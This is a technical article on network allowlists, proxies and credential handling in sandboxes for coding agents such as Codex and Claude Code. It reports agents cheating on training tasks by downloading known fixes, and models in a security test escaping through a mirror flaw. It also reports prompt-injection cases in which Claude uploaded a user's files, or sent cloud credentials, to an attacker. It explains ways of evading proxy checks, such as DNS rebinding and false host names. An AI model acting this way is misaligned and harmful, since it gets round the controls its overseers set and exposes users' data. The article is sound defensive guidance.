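In Codex, Claude Code and Docker Sandboxes, a denial anywhere in the list overrides any permission. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training agents in sandboxes that use an ordered list, where a denial has to come before the broader permission it is meant to limit.

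Explicitly denying a host is useful even when the sandbox already blocks everything unlisted, if somebody can approve exceptions. OpenAI's policy for its own staff denies `pastebin.com`, a site where anyone can post text, so an employee can approve an unfamiliar domain but not that one.

Some settings in Codex and Claude Code can leave an allowlist with little or no effect. In the older Codex settings, one switch turns on network access for commands and another turns on the proxy that filters it. According to OpenAI, turning on only the first gives commands unrestricted direct access, and turning on only the second does nothing because the network stays off. In Claude Code, bypass mode leaves the sandbox on, but the proxy then lets commands connect to hosts outside the allowlist, while still blocking denied domains. As of late 2026, the allowlist applies in bypass mode only if the user sets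 `strictAllowlist` or an administrator locks the list.

### Names that point to local addresses

If an allowlist checks only the domain name, an allowed domain can still lead to the developer's own computer or office network, because a domain's owner can point it to any address. Services there often require no password because only trusted machines are supposed to reach them. On many cloud servers, the domain could also lead to 169.254.169.254, a local address that provides information about the machine and sometimes credentials.

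By default, Codex blocks access to the developer's own machine, private networks and link-local addresses (the range that contains the cloud address above), even when the host name is on the allowlist. To allow one local target, the user has to list `localhost` or the exact IP address; a wildcard isn't enough. A broader setting, `allow_local_binding`, permits names that resolve to local addresses. OpenAI turned it on for its own staff so that Codex could interact with `localhost`, which suggests that the default interferes with ordinary development.

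Anthropic's rule is looser. Claude Code refuses to connect to an allowed name that resolves only to the developer's own machine or to link-local addresses, but it does connect if the name resolves to a private intranet address, such as one in 10.0.0.0/8. Before version 2.1.284, its proxy connected to any address an allowed name resolved to. The check still doesn't apply when traffic goes through a company's own proxy, because that proxy looks up the address.

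DNS rebinding can also defeat a check of this kind. The owner of a domain returns a harmless address when the proxy checks the name and a local one when the proxy connects. OpenAI says Codex's best-effort check reduces this risk without eliminating it, and recommends a second control at a lower level, such as a firewall, for anyone who expects hostile name servers. The risk is small if the allowlist contains only a few well-known hosts, because their owners would have to take part in the attack. It is larger if the allowlist contains `*`.

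Using the same DNS answer for the check and the connection closes the gap. The proxy in *Tracekit Box* looks up a name once and connects to the address it checked. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock looks up every allowed name when the sandbox starts and keeps those addresses until the sandbox stops. This rules out wildcards, since a wildcard doesn't list the names to look up. A long session could also lose access to a registry that moved to new addresses partway through.

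### Five requests against one rule set

These three rules use Codex's syntax, with the network and its proxy both on and the local-address protection at its default:

```toml
"registry.npmjs.org"   = "allow"
"*.example.com"        = "allow"
"tracking.example.com" = "deny"
```

| Requested host | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org` | allowed | It matches the first rule exactly. |
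| `docs.example.com` | allowed | It is a subdomain of `example.com`. |
| `example.com` | not allowed | `*.example.com` covers subdomains only, and no other rule matches. |
| `tracking.example.com` | refused | It matches both the second and third rules, and the denial wins. |
| `wiki.example.com`, which resolves to 10.0.0.8 | refused | The name matches the second rule, but the address is private. |

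The developer could allow `example.com` by adding it as an exact host or changing the wildcard to `**.example.com`. The last request would succeed in Claude Code, which allows connections to private IP ranges if the hostname is on the allowlist.

None of the five results depends on what the program would do at the host. An upload to `registry.npmjs.org` would match the first rule just as a download does, so the allowlist doesn't prevent misuse of approved hosts.

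### What a proxy sees of encrypted traffic

A proxy that only opens tunnels gets the host name and port from the CONNECT request. It can usually also read a host name during TLS setup, when a program normally sends the server's name unencrypted. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a system for running coding-agent benchmarks. To catch disguised destinations, the system's proxy rejects a connection if the TLS name points to a different host from the one requested. Claude Code's proxy relies only on the requested name by default.

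Without decrypting the traffic, the proxy can't see which page or file the program requests, whether the program is downloading or uploading, or any of the content. To decrypt it, the proxy makes two encrypted connections, one with the program and one with the real server, and reads the data as it passes between them. The program accepts this only if it trusts a certificate authority that belongs to the proxy.

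Decrypting traffic allows much finer rules. Docker's *Local policy* describes rules for Docker Sandboxes that can match an HTTP request's method, path and query parameters, so a developer can allow only part of a service. *AgentBouncer* also evaluates the request body.

Zarov and colleagues needed path rules because their agents had learned to cheat by downloading answers from GitHub. They train models on real bugs from public repositories, where the correct fix is already online. After removing the fix from the project's own history, they audited 66 sessions on one set of tasks and found that in 24 of them the agent had downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, against 0.05 for the others.

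Setting up a task involves downloading the project and its libraries, so the network couldn't always be turned off. Blocking only GitHub wouldn't have been enough, because the public Go module server provides any later version of a project's code, including the version with the fix. The rules for these tasks therefore first deny every path on that server that leads to the project or to copies of it, and then allow the rest. A rule based on the host name could only have allowed or blocked the whole server.

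A rule can also limit which HTTP methods the agent uses. The method is the word at the start of a web request that indicates its purpose. GET retrieves a page or file, and POST normally submits data. In Codex cloud, OpenAI lets users restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which blocks POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE. This would have stopped the upload in OpenAI's example of the malicious bug report, because the script sent the developer's last commit in a POST request.

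Allowing GET requests but blocking POST makes data theft harder but not impossible, because a GET request can carry data in its URL. The limit can also break harmless work, because Git normally sends a POST request to list the data it needs when downloading a repository over HTTPS. HTTPS encrypts the request method, so a proxy must decrypt the traffic to enforce the limit.

Decryption requires work on every tool in the sandbox. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers sandboxes for a model's agents, describes installing a certificate authority in the operating system and in the separate trust lists of programming languages, then configuring common package managers to use it. Some applications keep their own trust lists and have to be configured individually. Others use certificate pinning, meaning they accept only a particular certificate or authority, and can't work with decryption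 at all. INNOQ's developer chose a tunnelling proxy to avoid this work.

A decrypting proxy also handles every password and token in readable form, so a flaw in it exposes more than a flaw in a proxy that only copies encrypted data.

Claude Code has an experimental setting, `network.tlsTerminate`, that decrypts traffic so that credentials can be hidden from sandboxed commands. It doesn't filter content. A command gets a placeholder instead of the real token, and the proxy inserts the token in requests to hosts the user has named. A malicious library that copied the placeholder couldn't use it elsewhere. Requests to Amazon's cloud are harder to handle because the program signs the content of each one with its secret key. The proxy has to sign them again with the real key, which Anthropic notes isn't possible for some requests, such as streaming uploads.

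To inspect Claude Code's traffic, users have to replace the built-in proxy with their own. Claude Code's allowed and denied domains, approval requests and local-address check don't apply to traffic the replacement handles, so it has to provide its own.

### Name lookups and other traffic

Before connecting to a host, a program normally asks a DNS server for the host's address. The request contains the name and may reach a server run by the domain's owner. A program can therefore leak small amounts of data in the names it looks up, even if it never connects to the host.

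A sandbox with no direct route prevents this, because a command inside can't contact a DNS server and the proxy does the lookups. *Tracekit Box* describes a proxy that also waits for someone to approve an unlisted name before looking it up. INNOQ's firewall rules allow DNS queries to any server, and the developer lists closing this gap as a future step.

Lookups also help diagnose a failed connection in Claude Code. If a tool uses the proxy but the host it requests isn't allowed, the result is an approval request or a 403 error. If a tool ignores the proxy, it usually gets a network or name-resolution error, such as "Could not resolve host". Adding the host to the allowlist fixes only the first problem.

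In Claude Code, only TCP connections can leave the sandbox. This excludes `ping` and anything that uses UDP, including HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol. On Linux, Git can reach a server over SSH from the sandbox if the host is allowed on port 22. This doesn't work on macOS because the SSH tunnel can't authenticate to the proxy, so Anthropic suggests switching the repository to HTTPS.

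OpenAI's filtering proxy for Codex also offers SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, and supports UDP through it by default. However, a program must support SOCKS5 to use it. Docker sends all outbound TCP traffic from its sandboxes, including SSH, through a proxy on the host, and blocks UDP unless the user turns on an experimental feature.

Another design doesn't require tools to know about the proxy. The sandboxes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* use a component that reads each network packet a command sends and opens a new connection for traffic the policy allows. A database driver can then connect as usual, and a blocked connection looks like an ordinary network failure.

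A tunnel without TLS lacks the second copy of the host name, and the proxy may not be able to parse its traffic. *Tracekit Box* permits such a tunnel only if the allowlist entry gives the port as well as the host, so a developer who wants to use a database this way has to include its port in the entry.

Sandboxes can also block access to local servers. On Linux, each command in Claude Code's sandbox has its own `localhost`, so a test can use a server it started but can't directly reach a database already running on the developer's machine.

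### Rules that depend on time or source

An agent doesn't need the same access throughout a task. Sandlock can cut off network access when the tests start. Codex cloud does this earlier, after a setup phase that installs what the environment's configuration specifies. The agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access for that environment.

OpenAI applies the same division to secrets. Secrets that the user has configured for a cloud environment are available during setup, for example to download a company's private packages, but Codex removes them before the agent starts. By the time the model first reads text that a stranger may have written, it has no access to the secrets and, by default, no internet access.

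The setup phase has its own risk, because it combines internet access, secrets and third-party code. A malicious library could steal a secret during installation, before the agent starts. The offline agent also can't download a library it turns out to need, so the developer has to add it to the setup and start again, or open the network.

When the sandbox switches from the setup phase to the stricter policy, a program started during setup could keep using a tunnel it had already opened. Zarov and colleagues handle this by closing every connection made under the old policy, including tunnels still waiting for a reply. The command that changes the policy finishes only when the new one is in force, and the agent runs its first command after that.

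Web search needs a separate rule because the search tool doesn't run inside the sandbox. By default, Codex searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains and returns stored results instead of fetching live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to hidden instructions on arbitrary pages. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted, since a page may have contained such instructions when OpenAI indexed it. A cached search also sends no request to the website, so an attacker who runs the site can't collect data from the addresses the agent asks for.

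Cached search may miss recent pages or return outdated versions. Users can choose live search instead, which is the default in Codex's Full Access mode, where the sandbox is off. OpenAI's policy for its own staff allows only cached search.

Claude Code's web-fetching tool also works outside the sandbox, and the sandbox's `allowedDomains` list doesn't limit it. However, a rule that lets the tool fetch from a domain also lets sandboxed commands connect to that domain. A developer who permits a documentation site so that the agent can read it also lets every script the agent runs connect there.

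Even a sandbox that permits connections only to the model's own service may leave web search and code execution available to the agent. According to *Who Grades the Agent?*, model providers offer these tools on their own servers, and that traffic never passes through the sandbox's proxy. The paper's benchmark system therefore sends model requests through a separate relay, which by default forwards only the requests needed to run the model. The relay also adds the provider's key, as the proxy in Docker Sandboxes does.

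### A complete configuration

*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a full set-up for one developer on one laptop. The agent runs in a virtual machine, or in a container if it needs the graphics card. Both send their traffic through the same small proxy, tinyproxy, and the laptop's firewall stops it from taking any other route.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| tinyproxy | Opens tunnels to port 443 only, and refuses any host that the allowlist doesn't match |
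| Permanent firewall rules | Drop traffic from the agent's user account to private networks, including the developer's own private network of devices |
| Firewall rules for a container session | Let the agent's account connect to the proxy and reject everything else |
| Firewall rules for a virtual-machine session | Accept connections to the proxy, requests for a network address, and `ping`-type messages; forward nothing to other machines |

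The allowlist covers Arch Linux mirrors, the Python package index, Hugging Face, GitHub, PyTorch and a few model services. When the agent installs a Python package, pip requests a tunnel to the package index through tinyproxy, which finds the name on the list and connects. If a script in that package tries to connect directly, the firewall blocks it. Tinyproxy only opens tunnels to port 443, so unencrypted web requests and Git over SSH fail, and the agent has to use HTTPS with GitHub.

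The entries are regular expressions, patterns that need more care than a plain list of hosts. A pattern that doesn't mark both the start and end of a name also matches longer names that contain the same text, and an attacker could register one of those.

The firewall rules also conflicted at first. The proxy's address, 10.201.0.1, is in a private range that the permanent rules block, and in nftables, traffic blocked by one set of rules stays blocked even if another set accepts it. The script that starts a session therefore adds an exception for the proxy, and another script removes it afterwards. Without the exception, the sandbox would have no network access, so the omission would be easy to notice.

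Winninger's network proxy doesn't decrypt web traffic, so the sandbox doesn't need an extra certificate authority, but the proxy can't distinguish downloads from uploads on GitHub. NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source sandbox released in March 2026, decrypts traffic with a temporary certificate authority, so it can apply rules to HTTP methods and URL paths.

The system is about 1,500 lines of scripts and configuration, and Winninger calls it a prototype. The paper's experiment tested how well a small model finds planted flaws in code; it did not test the network rules. Winninger designed the system before OpenShell came out and now recommends replacing its virtual-machine and network parts with those from NVIDIA's OpenShell.

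## What risks remain when only approved domains are reachable?

An allowlist entry such as `github.com` approves a server by name, but most of the content on that server comes from people outside the company that runs it. GitHub serves code, bug reports and comments from anyone with an account, and npm's registry serves packages from anyone who signs up to publish. Many such hosts also accept uploads. Even when the allowlist works as designed, strangers' text and code can therefore enter the sandbox from an approved host, and the developer's data can be sent to one.

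According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, any approach that allows outbound traffic "can still leak data the agent can read". Anthropic also tells companies building their own proxy that the agent can send data to any domain on the proxy's allowlist.

Ready-made allowlists can approve many unknown parties at once. OpenAI's "Common dependencies" list for Codex cloud has 71 domains, including three large code hosts and `google.com`. The default list for Anthropic's cloud sessions has more than 100 entries, some of them wildcards. One is `*.amazonaws.com`, which covers storage that any Amazon cloud customer can rent. An attacker can therefore get space on an approved host without breaking into it.

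Four risks remain. An approved host can deliver hostile content, and it can receive private data. A program can also supply a false host name to get past a check that relies on that name. Finally, the boundary may have a gap because of a configuration mistake or a software flaw.

### Hostile content from an approved host

OpenAI warns that an agent with internet access may pick up malware, vulnerable code or hidden instructions, which could be in a library's README. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) makes the same point about connectors, the plug-ins that link an agent to an outside service: "An audited connector isn't the same as audited data". A GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still load a stranger's README into the model's prompt.

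Developers can pin a third-party library to an exact version, verify its signature and read its source. Anthropic notes that these usual precautions address hostile code but miss prompt injection. A signature shows who published a README, but that person may be the attacker. A pinned version stays the same, whereas a remote tool can change its behaviour after the developer has approved it. Anthropic advises trying an unreviewed remote tool on fake data first.

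One defence is to allow access to only part of each approved host. Zarov and colleagues let their machine-learning environments download Python packages and pre-trained models but blocked datasets from Hugging Face, which hosts both models and datasets. Rules this narrow usually require a proxy that decrypts the traffic, and a permitted download can still be malicious.

An organisation can run an internal mirror, a server that keeps copies of packages from public registries, and put it on the allowlist in place of those registries. When the agent runs `npm install`, npm requests the package from the mirror, which either returns its stored copy or fetches the package from the public registry and stores a copy. The organisation can use the mirror to decide which packages and versions agents may install, and code in the sandbox can no longer contact the public registry directly.

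A mirror that fetches any package on request will deliver a malicious one just as the registry would. The protection comes from having someone choose which packages the mirror carries. That person has to add new libraries and bring in security fixes promptly, and the agent can't install a library until they have approved it.

The mirror is also part of the sandbox's boundary, because it has the internet access that the sandbox lacks. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in a security test had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the mirror software, which was their only permitted network path. Fortune (2026) reported that the vendor has since fixed the flaw.

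A third defence is to scan text before it enters the model's prompt. Anthropic routes tool calls in Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, through proxies that can inspect the results, and a small, fast model can do the scanning. This adds delay and misses some attacks. Anthropic still prefers it to checking logs afterwards, because once hidden instructions have redirected an agent, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Scanning the prompt does not protect against hostile code in a library that the agent installs and runs without reading.

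### Private data sent to an approved host

Anthropic learned of this problem in Cowork from an outside party. Cowork runs its commands in a virtual machine, whose allowlist included `api.anthropic.com` because the product can't work without its model. A malicious file in the user's working folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account at Anthropic. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the allowlist, and Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

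Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that it gives whatever runs in the sandbox access to every function of the host. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. In this case the host offered both a language model and file storage, and the developers had needed only the model.

To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy that intercepts traffic to its own service and passes only requests carrying the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key even though their destination is allowed. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf. Anthropic had to put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. A company that wanted the same protection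 for other services would have to work out a separate rule for each.

Download-only access is easier to set up. Codex cloud can limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which blocks ordinary uploads but leaves the gaps described earlier and can break Git. The limit suits package registries and documentation sites, where the agent only needs to read. It wouldn't have worked for Cowork, because programs normally send prompts to a model in POST requests. OpenAI describes the limit as a setting for a whole environment, so one service that needs POST could force the user to lift it for every host. Rules for individual hosts, which Docker Sandboxes supports, avoid that problem but take longer to write.

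Narrower host names also help in some cases. A developer who needs one interface can approve `api.example.com` instead of all of `*.example.com`, although more requests will fail because many services spread their work over several hosts. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as `github.com` can enable data theft. A narrower name doesn't help much there, because GitHub keeps everyone's repositories under the same one. Requests to the developer's repository differ from requests to an attacker's in their path and the account that makes them.

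### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

An agent can't leak a secret that its sandbox keeps out of reach. In February 2026, Anthropic tested on its own staff how easily an agent leaks one it can reach. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's set-up steps included an instruction to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little basis for flagging it. A network allowlist would have stopped the theft if it didn't include the server, but blocking access to the credentials file would have protected those credentials whatever the destination.

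NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task needs. Ideally, these credentials come from a credential broker, a service that issues short-lived tokens, so that a stolen token soon stops working. Long-running sandboxes also collect secrets from earlier projects, so NVIDIA suggests rebuilding the sandboxes on a schedule, such as weekly for a virtual machine. Both measures take time, because developers have to set up credentials for each task and wait for the sandbox to restart.

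Many tasks do need a key, for example to query a company's issue tracker. A proxy can add it to the request, as Docker Sandboxes does with the model's key. This is called credential injection, and Anthropic's cloud sessions offer it under the name "network secrets":

1. The user stores the key in the cloud environment's settings and lists the hosts that may receive it.
2. A command in the virtual machine sends a request to one of those hosts without the key.
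3. After the request has left the virtual machine, Anthropic's proxy recognises the host and adds the key.
4. The service answers as if the command had supplied the key, which never appears in the session's files or environment variables.

Willison's external sandboxes do the same through their own proxy, and Claude Code on a developer's computer does it with the placeholders described earlier.

When a proxy injects the key into requests, a hostile program in the sandbox can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. The program can still use the key from inside the sandbox, because the proxy also adds it to any request the program sends to the approved host. Anthropic warns that an agent with broad credentials for an allowed domain might use that domain to send data out or trigger other network requests. The key therefore also needs narrow permissions, such as read-only access to one project.

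In Anthropic's cloud sessions, storing a secret usually allows access to its hosts, even if the environment's network setting would otherwise block them. Every session in the environment can use the secret, whoever started it. The secret's service must accept connections from the internet, not just from a company's internal network. The proxy never adds these secrets to requests for public registries such as npm and PyPI, or to requests from setup scripts, which run before the proxy connection exists.

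In the local version, mistakes in the settings can expose the key. If the user doesn't say which hosts may receive it, Anthropic's proxy adds it to requests for every host in the sandbox's `allowedDomains` setting. When only part of a file is secret, the user can supply a pattern to find that part, but if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the whole file readable on Linux. On macOS, Claude Code normally blocks credential files completely, so tools that use them to log in stop working.

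A company can avoid decrypting traffic by giving the agent a tool for each service it needs. Anthropic's example is a Git tool that passes the agent's commands to a service outside the sandbox, which logs in to the remote repository. The agent has access only to the tool. Someone has to build each tool, and it supports only the operations its builder included.

### A token limited to one repository

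Suppose a developer has access to 30 repositories on GitHub, including `shop`, a web store, and `payroll`, which is private. The developer starts a cloud session in Claude Code with only `shop` attached. While fixing a bug, the agent reads a library's README that contains a hidden instruction to copy the source of `payroll`.

The session has only a narrow credential. A proxy outside the virtual machine replaces it with the developer's real GitHub token. The table applies Anthropic's documented rules for this proxy.

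| Request from the session | Result |
|---|---|
| Push a fix to a branch of `shop` | allowed |
| Comment on a bug report in `shop` | allowed |
| Read `payroll` through GitHub's programming interface | refused, because the repository isn't attached |
| Download a stranger's public repository as an archive | refused, for the same reason |
| Read one file from that public repository at `raw.githubusercontent.com` | allowed, because the host is on the default allowlist |
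| Delete a branch of `shop`, or push a tag | refused |

The agent can't carry out the hidden instruction, even if it tries. If the sandbox had contained an ordinary token for all 30 repositories, the request for `payroll` would have succeeded.

`shop` is still exposed. The agent can push to any of its branches, including the main one, unless the developer sets up branch protection on GitHub. It can also post text in comments, which anyone can read if `shop` is public. Single files from strangers' repositories can still enter the sandbox, so the limit does little to keep out hostile content.

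The narrower access also interrupts ordinary work. If `shop` depends on code in another private repository, the developer has to attach that repository too, which widens the agent's access again. The proxy blocks GraphQL, one of GitHub's two programming interfaces, so commands such as `gh pr` and `gh issue` fail even for `shop`. The agent can usually use its built-in GitHub tools or the other interface, but it can't reach GitHub's project boards. Putting a personal token in the environment doesn't unblock GraphQL, and it exposes the token to every command in the session.

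A developer working locally can get a similar limit by creating a GitHub token that covers only one repository. Anthropic's example settings hide the token from commands in the sandbox and add it only to requests to `api.github.com`.

### A host name the program supplies

By default, Claude Code's proxy decides whether to allow a request based on the host name the program supplies. Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox could therefore reach hosts that aren't on the allowlist. This check works well against accidents and ordinary tools, which have no reason to disguise where they are connecting, but is weaker against code written to get past it, such as a malicious library.

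For stronger guarantees, Anthropic recommends a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. The system in *Who Grades the Agent?* instead compares the requested name with the one in the TLS setup, a check that needs fewer resources but can't examine the request itself. Full inspection also gives an organisation better control over uploads.

Besides needing certificates and exposing passwords to the proxy, traffic inspection can require loosening the sandbox elsewhere. On macOS, some command-line tools written in Go, including GitHub's `gh`, may fail to verify certificates inside the sandbox. Anthropic provides a setting, `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation`, to fix this for users with an inspecting proxy. The alternative is to run those tools outside the sandbox, where no network rules apply to them.

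Anthropic says it is actively developing stronger isolation for encrypted traffic. Until that is available, developers who use the default proxy have to assume that hostile code might get data past it, which is another reason to keep secrets out of the sandbox.

### A boundary with a gap in it

All these defences assume that the sandbox blocks every other route. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration left supposedly closed test environments connected to the internet, and that neither Anthropic nor the partner running them had noticed.

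The boundary therefore needs testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying its configuration and then by trying to escape. During this test, a person should supervise closely and the model should have no internet access. Ideally, the test should run inside a second sandbox.

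A developer with a laptop can catch the common mistakes with much less work by repeating the simple checks described earlier after an update, settings change or restart. If the sandbox injects credentials, the developer can also ask the agent to print the file or variable that holds the key and check that only a placeholder appears.

Tests like these find wrong settings but rarely find an unknown flaw in the software. Anthropic reports that the long-established parts of its sandboxes, such as gVisor and seccomp, have been dependable, while its own allowlist proxy failed in Cowork. That is a reason to prefer components that many attackers have already tried to break, though it doesn't guarantee safety, since the mirror software in OpenAI's incident was another company's product. A second layer, such as a firewall behind the proxy, limits what an attacker gains from a flaw in the first.

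Testing and repair also delay other work. Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models while it added safeguards, and OpenAI accepted slower research under stricter controls until the flaws were patched.

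## Why does blocking the network push users toward workarounds?

An allowlist that prevents theft also blocks the developer's own tools whenever they need an unlisted host. Developers notice those failures at once, but they rarely learn of a theft that the list prevented. Coding agents also let developers stop the failures quickly by widening a rule, exempting a single command, or turning the limit off.

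### Ordinary work that fails

Some failures happen because a host is missing from the allowlist, and adding it fixes them. An install stops when a library tries to download part of itself from an unlisted host. A command can't fetch the documentation page that explains an error, and a test fails when it calls an outside service, such as a payment company's test server.

Other failures persist after the developer allows the host, because the tool itself doesn't work with the sandbox. The table gives examples from Anthropic's October 2026 documentation for Claude Code.

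| Task | What goes wrong | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Run JavaScript tests with Jest | The tests hang or fail, because a file-watching tool is incompatible with the sandbox | Run Jest without the file watcher |
| Use Docker | Commands fail | Exempt the Docker commands the project needs |
| Use `gh`, `gcloud` or `terraform` on a Mac | The tool may fail to verify certificates | Exempt the tool |
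| Push to a Git server over SSH on a Mac | The connection fails even if the list includes the host | Switch to HTTPS, or exempt Git's network commands |
| Query a remote database | Most drivers can't connect | Exempt the command that needs the database |
| Test against a server already running on the same Mac | The command can't connect | Open every local port |
| Test against a server already running on the same Linux machine | The command can't connect | Exempt the command |
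| Log in through a browser on a Mac | The command can't open the browser | Let commands control other apps, or exempt the one that opens the browser |

In six of the eight rows, the documentation suggests exempting the command from the sandbox, which lets it run with the developer's full access. A developer who follows this advice can end up with a sandbox that no longer covers Docker, Terraform or the database scripts, which are some of the most powerful tools in a project.

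Vendors can fix some of these failures without dropping the allowlist. As of March 2026, Docker's *Network policies* described an experimental sandbox whose proxy handled only web traffic and blocked all other TCP connections, including those made by most database drivers. Docker's current sandboxes pass these connections through the proxy on the host.

### Errors that point the wrong way

A blocked request often produces an error message about a different problem. Magpie, an Apache Software Foundation project, includes a restrictive set-up for Claude Code. Its maintainers' catalogue of the failures that such a set-up causes, *Sandbox troubleshooting*, says that an over-restrictive sandbox breaks legitimate work "in ways that look like unrelated bugs".

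On a Mac, for example, GitHub's command-line tool `gh` may report that a request requires authentication even though the developer is logged in and the same command works in an ordinary terminal. The sandbox has stopped `gh` from reading its token from the macOS keychain, so `gh` sends the request without it. Logging in again, as the message suggests, wouldn't help.

When the sandbox blocks a test from using a local port, the test may fail with the generic message "Address already in use", and the developer then looks for another program on that port. Podman, an alternative to Docker, shows an empty list of virtual machines while one is running, because the sandbox hides the folder that describes them. The developer may then create a second machine. The model reads the same messages, so it may also try to fix code that already works.

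Posts on OpenAI's user forum illustrate the confusion, though there are too few to show how common it is. In the thread *Codex internet access not working*, one user had turned on internet access for Codex cloud and added `api.openai.com` to the allowlist. The project's libraries downloaded during setup, but once the agent started, every request failed with `ENETUNREACH`, the code for an unreachable network. The user suspected a fault in the platform. An earlier reply had said that web requests from Node must go through the proxy named in an environment variable, but this user had already tried specifying the proxy, and no one in the thread established the cause.

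Another user, in *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, reported 403 errors from every custom domain, despite a setting that was supposed to remove the restrictions. The user asked OpenAI for either real outbound access or a review process for requesting domains. The user may be wrong that a hidden allowlist caused the errors, but people can't easily tell an unexplained block from a broken product.

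Better messages reduce this burden without loosening any rule. Apache Magpie has a script that runs after every command, looks for error texts listed in the catalogue, and prints a hint pointing to the matching entry.

### Who uses a sandbox, and who gave up

The most direct evidence of why developers avoid sandboxes is a small survey that Prasakis (2026) reported in October in *SideKernel*. Of the 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 were running their agents in a sandbox, seven had stopped, and 35 had never done so.

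Prasakis asked the 33 people with experience what had caused them difficulty and let them choose several answers. The most common answers were networking and having to set everything up from scratch, including tools and logins, but each was chosen by only eight people, about a quarter of the group. Seven chose sharing files with the sandbox, and five chose the initial installation. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

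The networking answer, "ports / localhost / networking", also combined several problems. It could mean that an allowlist blocked a host the developer needed, or that the developer couldn't use a browser outside a virtual machine to open a web server running inside it. A looser allowlist would fix only the first problem.

Six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Prasakis offered that answer only to former users, so the survey can't show how many current users agree.

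The 35 people who had never used a sandbox could also give several reasons.

| Reason for never using a sandbox | People, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 |
| Didn't know of any good options | 11 |
| The benefit didn't seem worth the effort | 9 |
| The agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient | 7 |
| Had looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

Most of this group had never thought about using a sandbox, so one that is on by default would probably matter more for them than a better allowlist.

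The share of users with some protection may be higher than 38%, because the survey counts seven people who relied on their agent's built-in sandbox (the fourth reason in the table) as never having used one. But the choice of respondents probably inflated the figure. Prasakis recruited from a personal professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online course groups, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis expects adoption among developers in general to be much lower and treats the results as anecdotal.

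Prasakis used the complaints to design SideKernel, a sandbox that runs Claude Code in a microVM on a Mac. Prasakis then compared it with four similar products on 23 capability tests, such as whether a file on the Mac can reach the sandbox without a restart. A product passed a test if it had a built-in way to do the job, however awkward. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 tests, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. Because Prasakis designed the tests and built one of the products, the scores are better evidence of which features exist than of which product is easiest to use.

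Docker Sandboxes passed all five networking tests, and SideKernel passed three. SideKernel automatically makes any server started inside the sandbox reachable from the Mac, which removes one of the most common annoyances. But its only control over outbound traffic is an on-off switch, with a single exception for Claude's own service, so a developer who needs one package registry has to allow access to the whole internet. Docker Sandboxes shows which domains the agent has contacted and lets the user allow or block each one while the agent is running. Prasakis plans to replace SideKernel's switch with a proxy and an allowlist.

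### What the bypass figures measure

Anthropic's usage figures for Claude Code cover far more people than Prasakis's survey, but they measure something different. As of June 2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.
- 62% had used bypass mode or had answered "don't ask again" to a request about a shell command.
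- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule that allows any shell command, and 43% have one that allows an interpreter such as Python or Node, which will run whatever code the agent gives it. The article doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of users who have a rule.

All these figures concern approval requests. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, so many of these people probably had no network block to work around. The figures also don't include anyone's reasons. The 62% includes both developers who once answered "don't ask again" for a harmless test command and those who work in bypass mode all day. Some of the bypass sessions may have run inside a container or virtual machine, where Anthropic tells people to use that mode.

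Users can choose a permissive setting and still pay attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of how developers supervise coding agents, cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default in August. In that mode, a reviewer model checks the agent's actions. Anthropic also cited an experiment with paid testers and the fact that users approved 97% of permission prompts. The June figures describe behaviour under an older default, but they still show that a large share of users will remove a check that interrupts them often. The article also reports that Gusto, a payroll-software company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of approval requests that they were moving toward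 bypassing the checks entirely.

Some of those users may have had a better option in Anthropic's sandbox, which would also have removed most of the permission prompts while still limiting what commands can reach.

### A daily cost and a rare benefit

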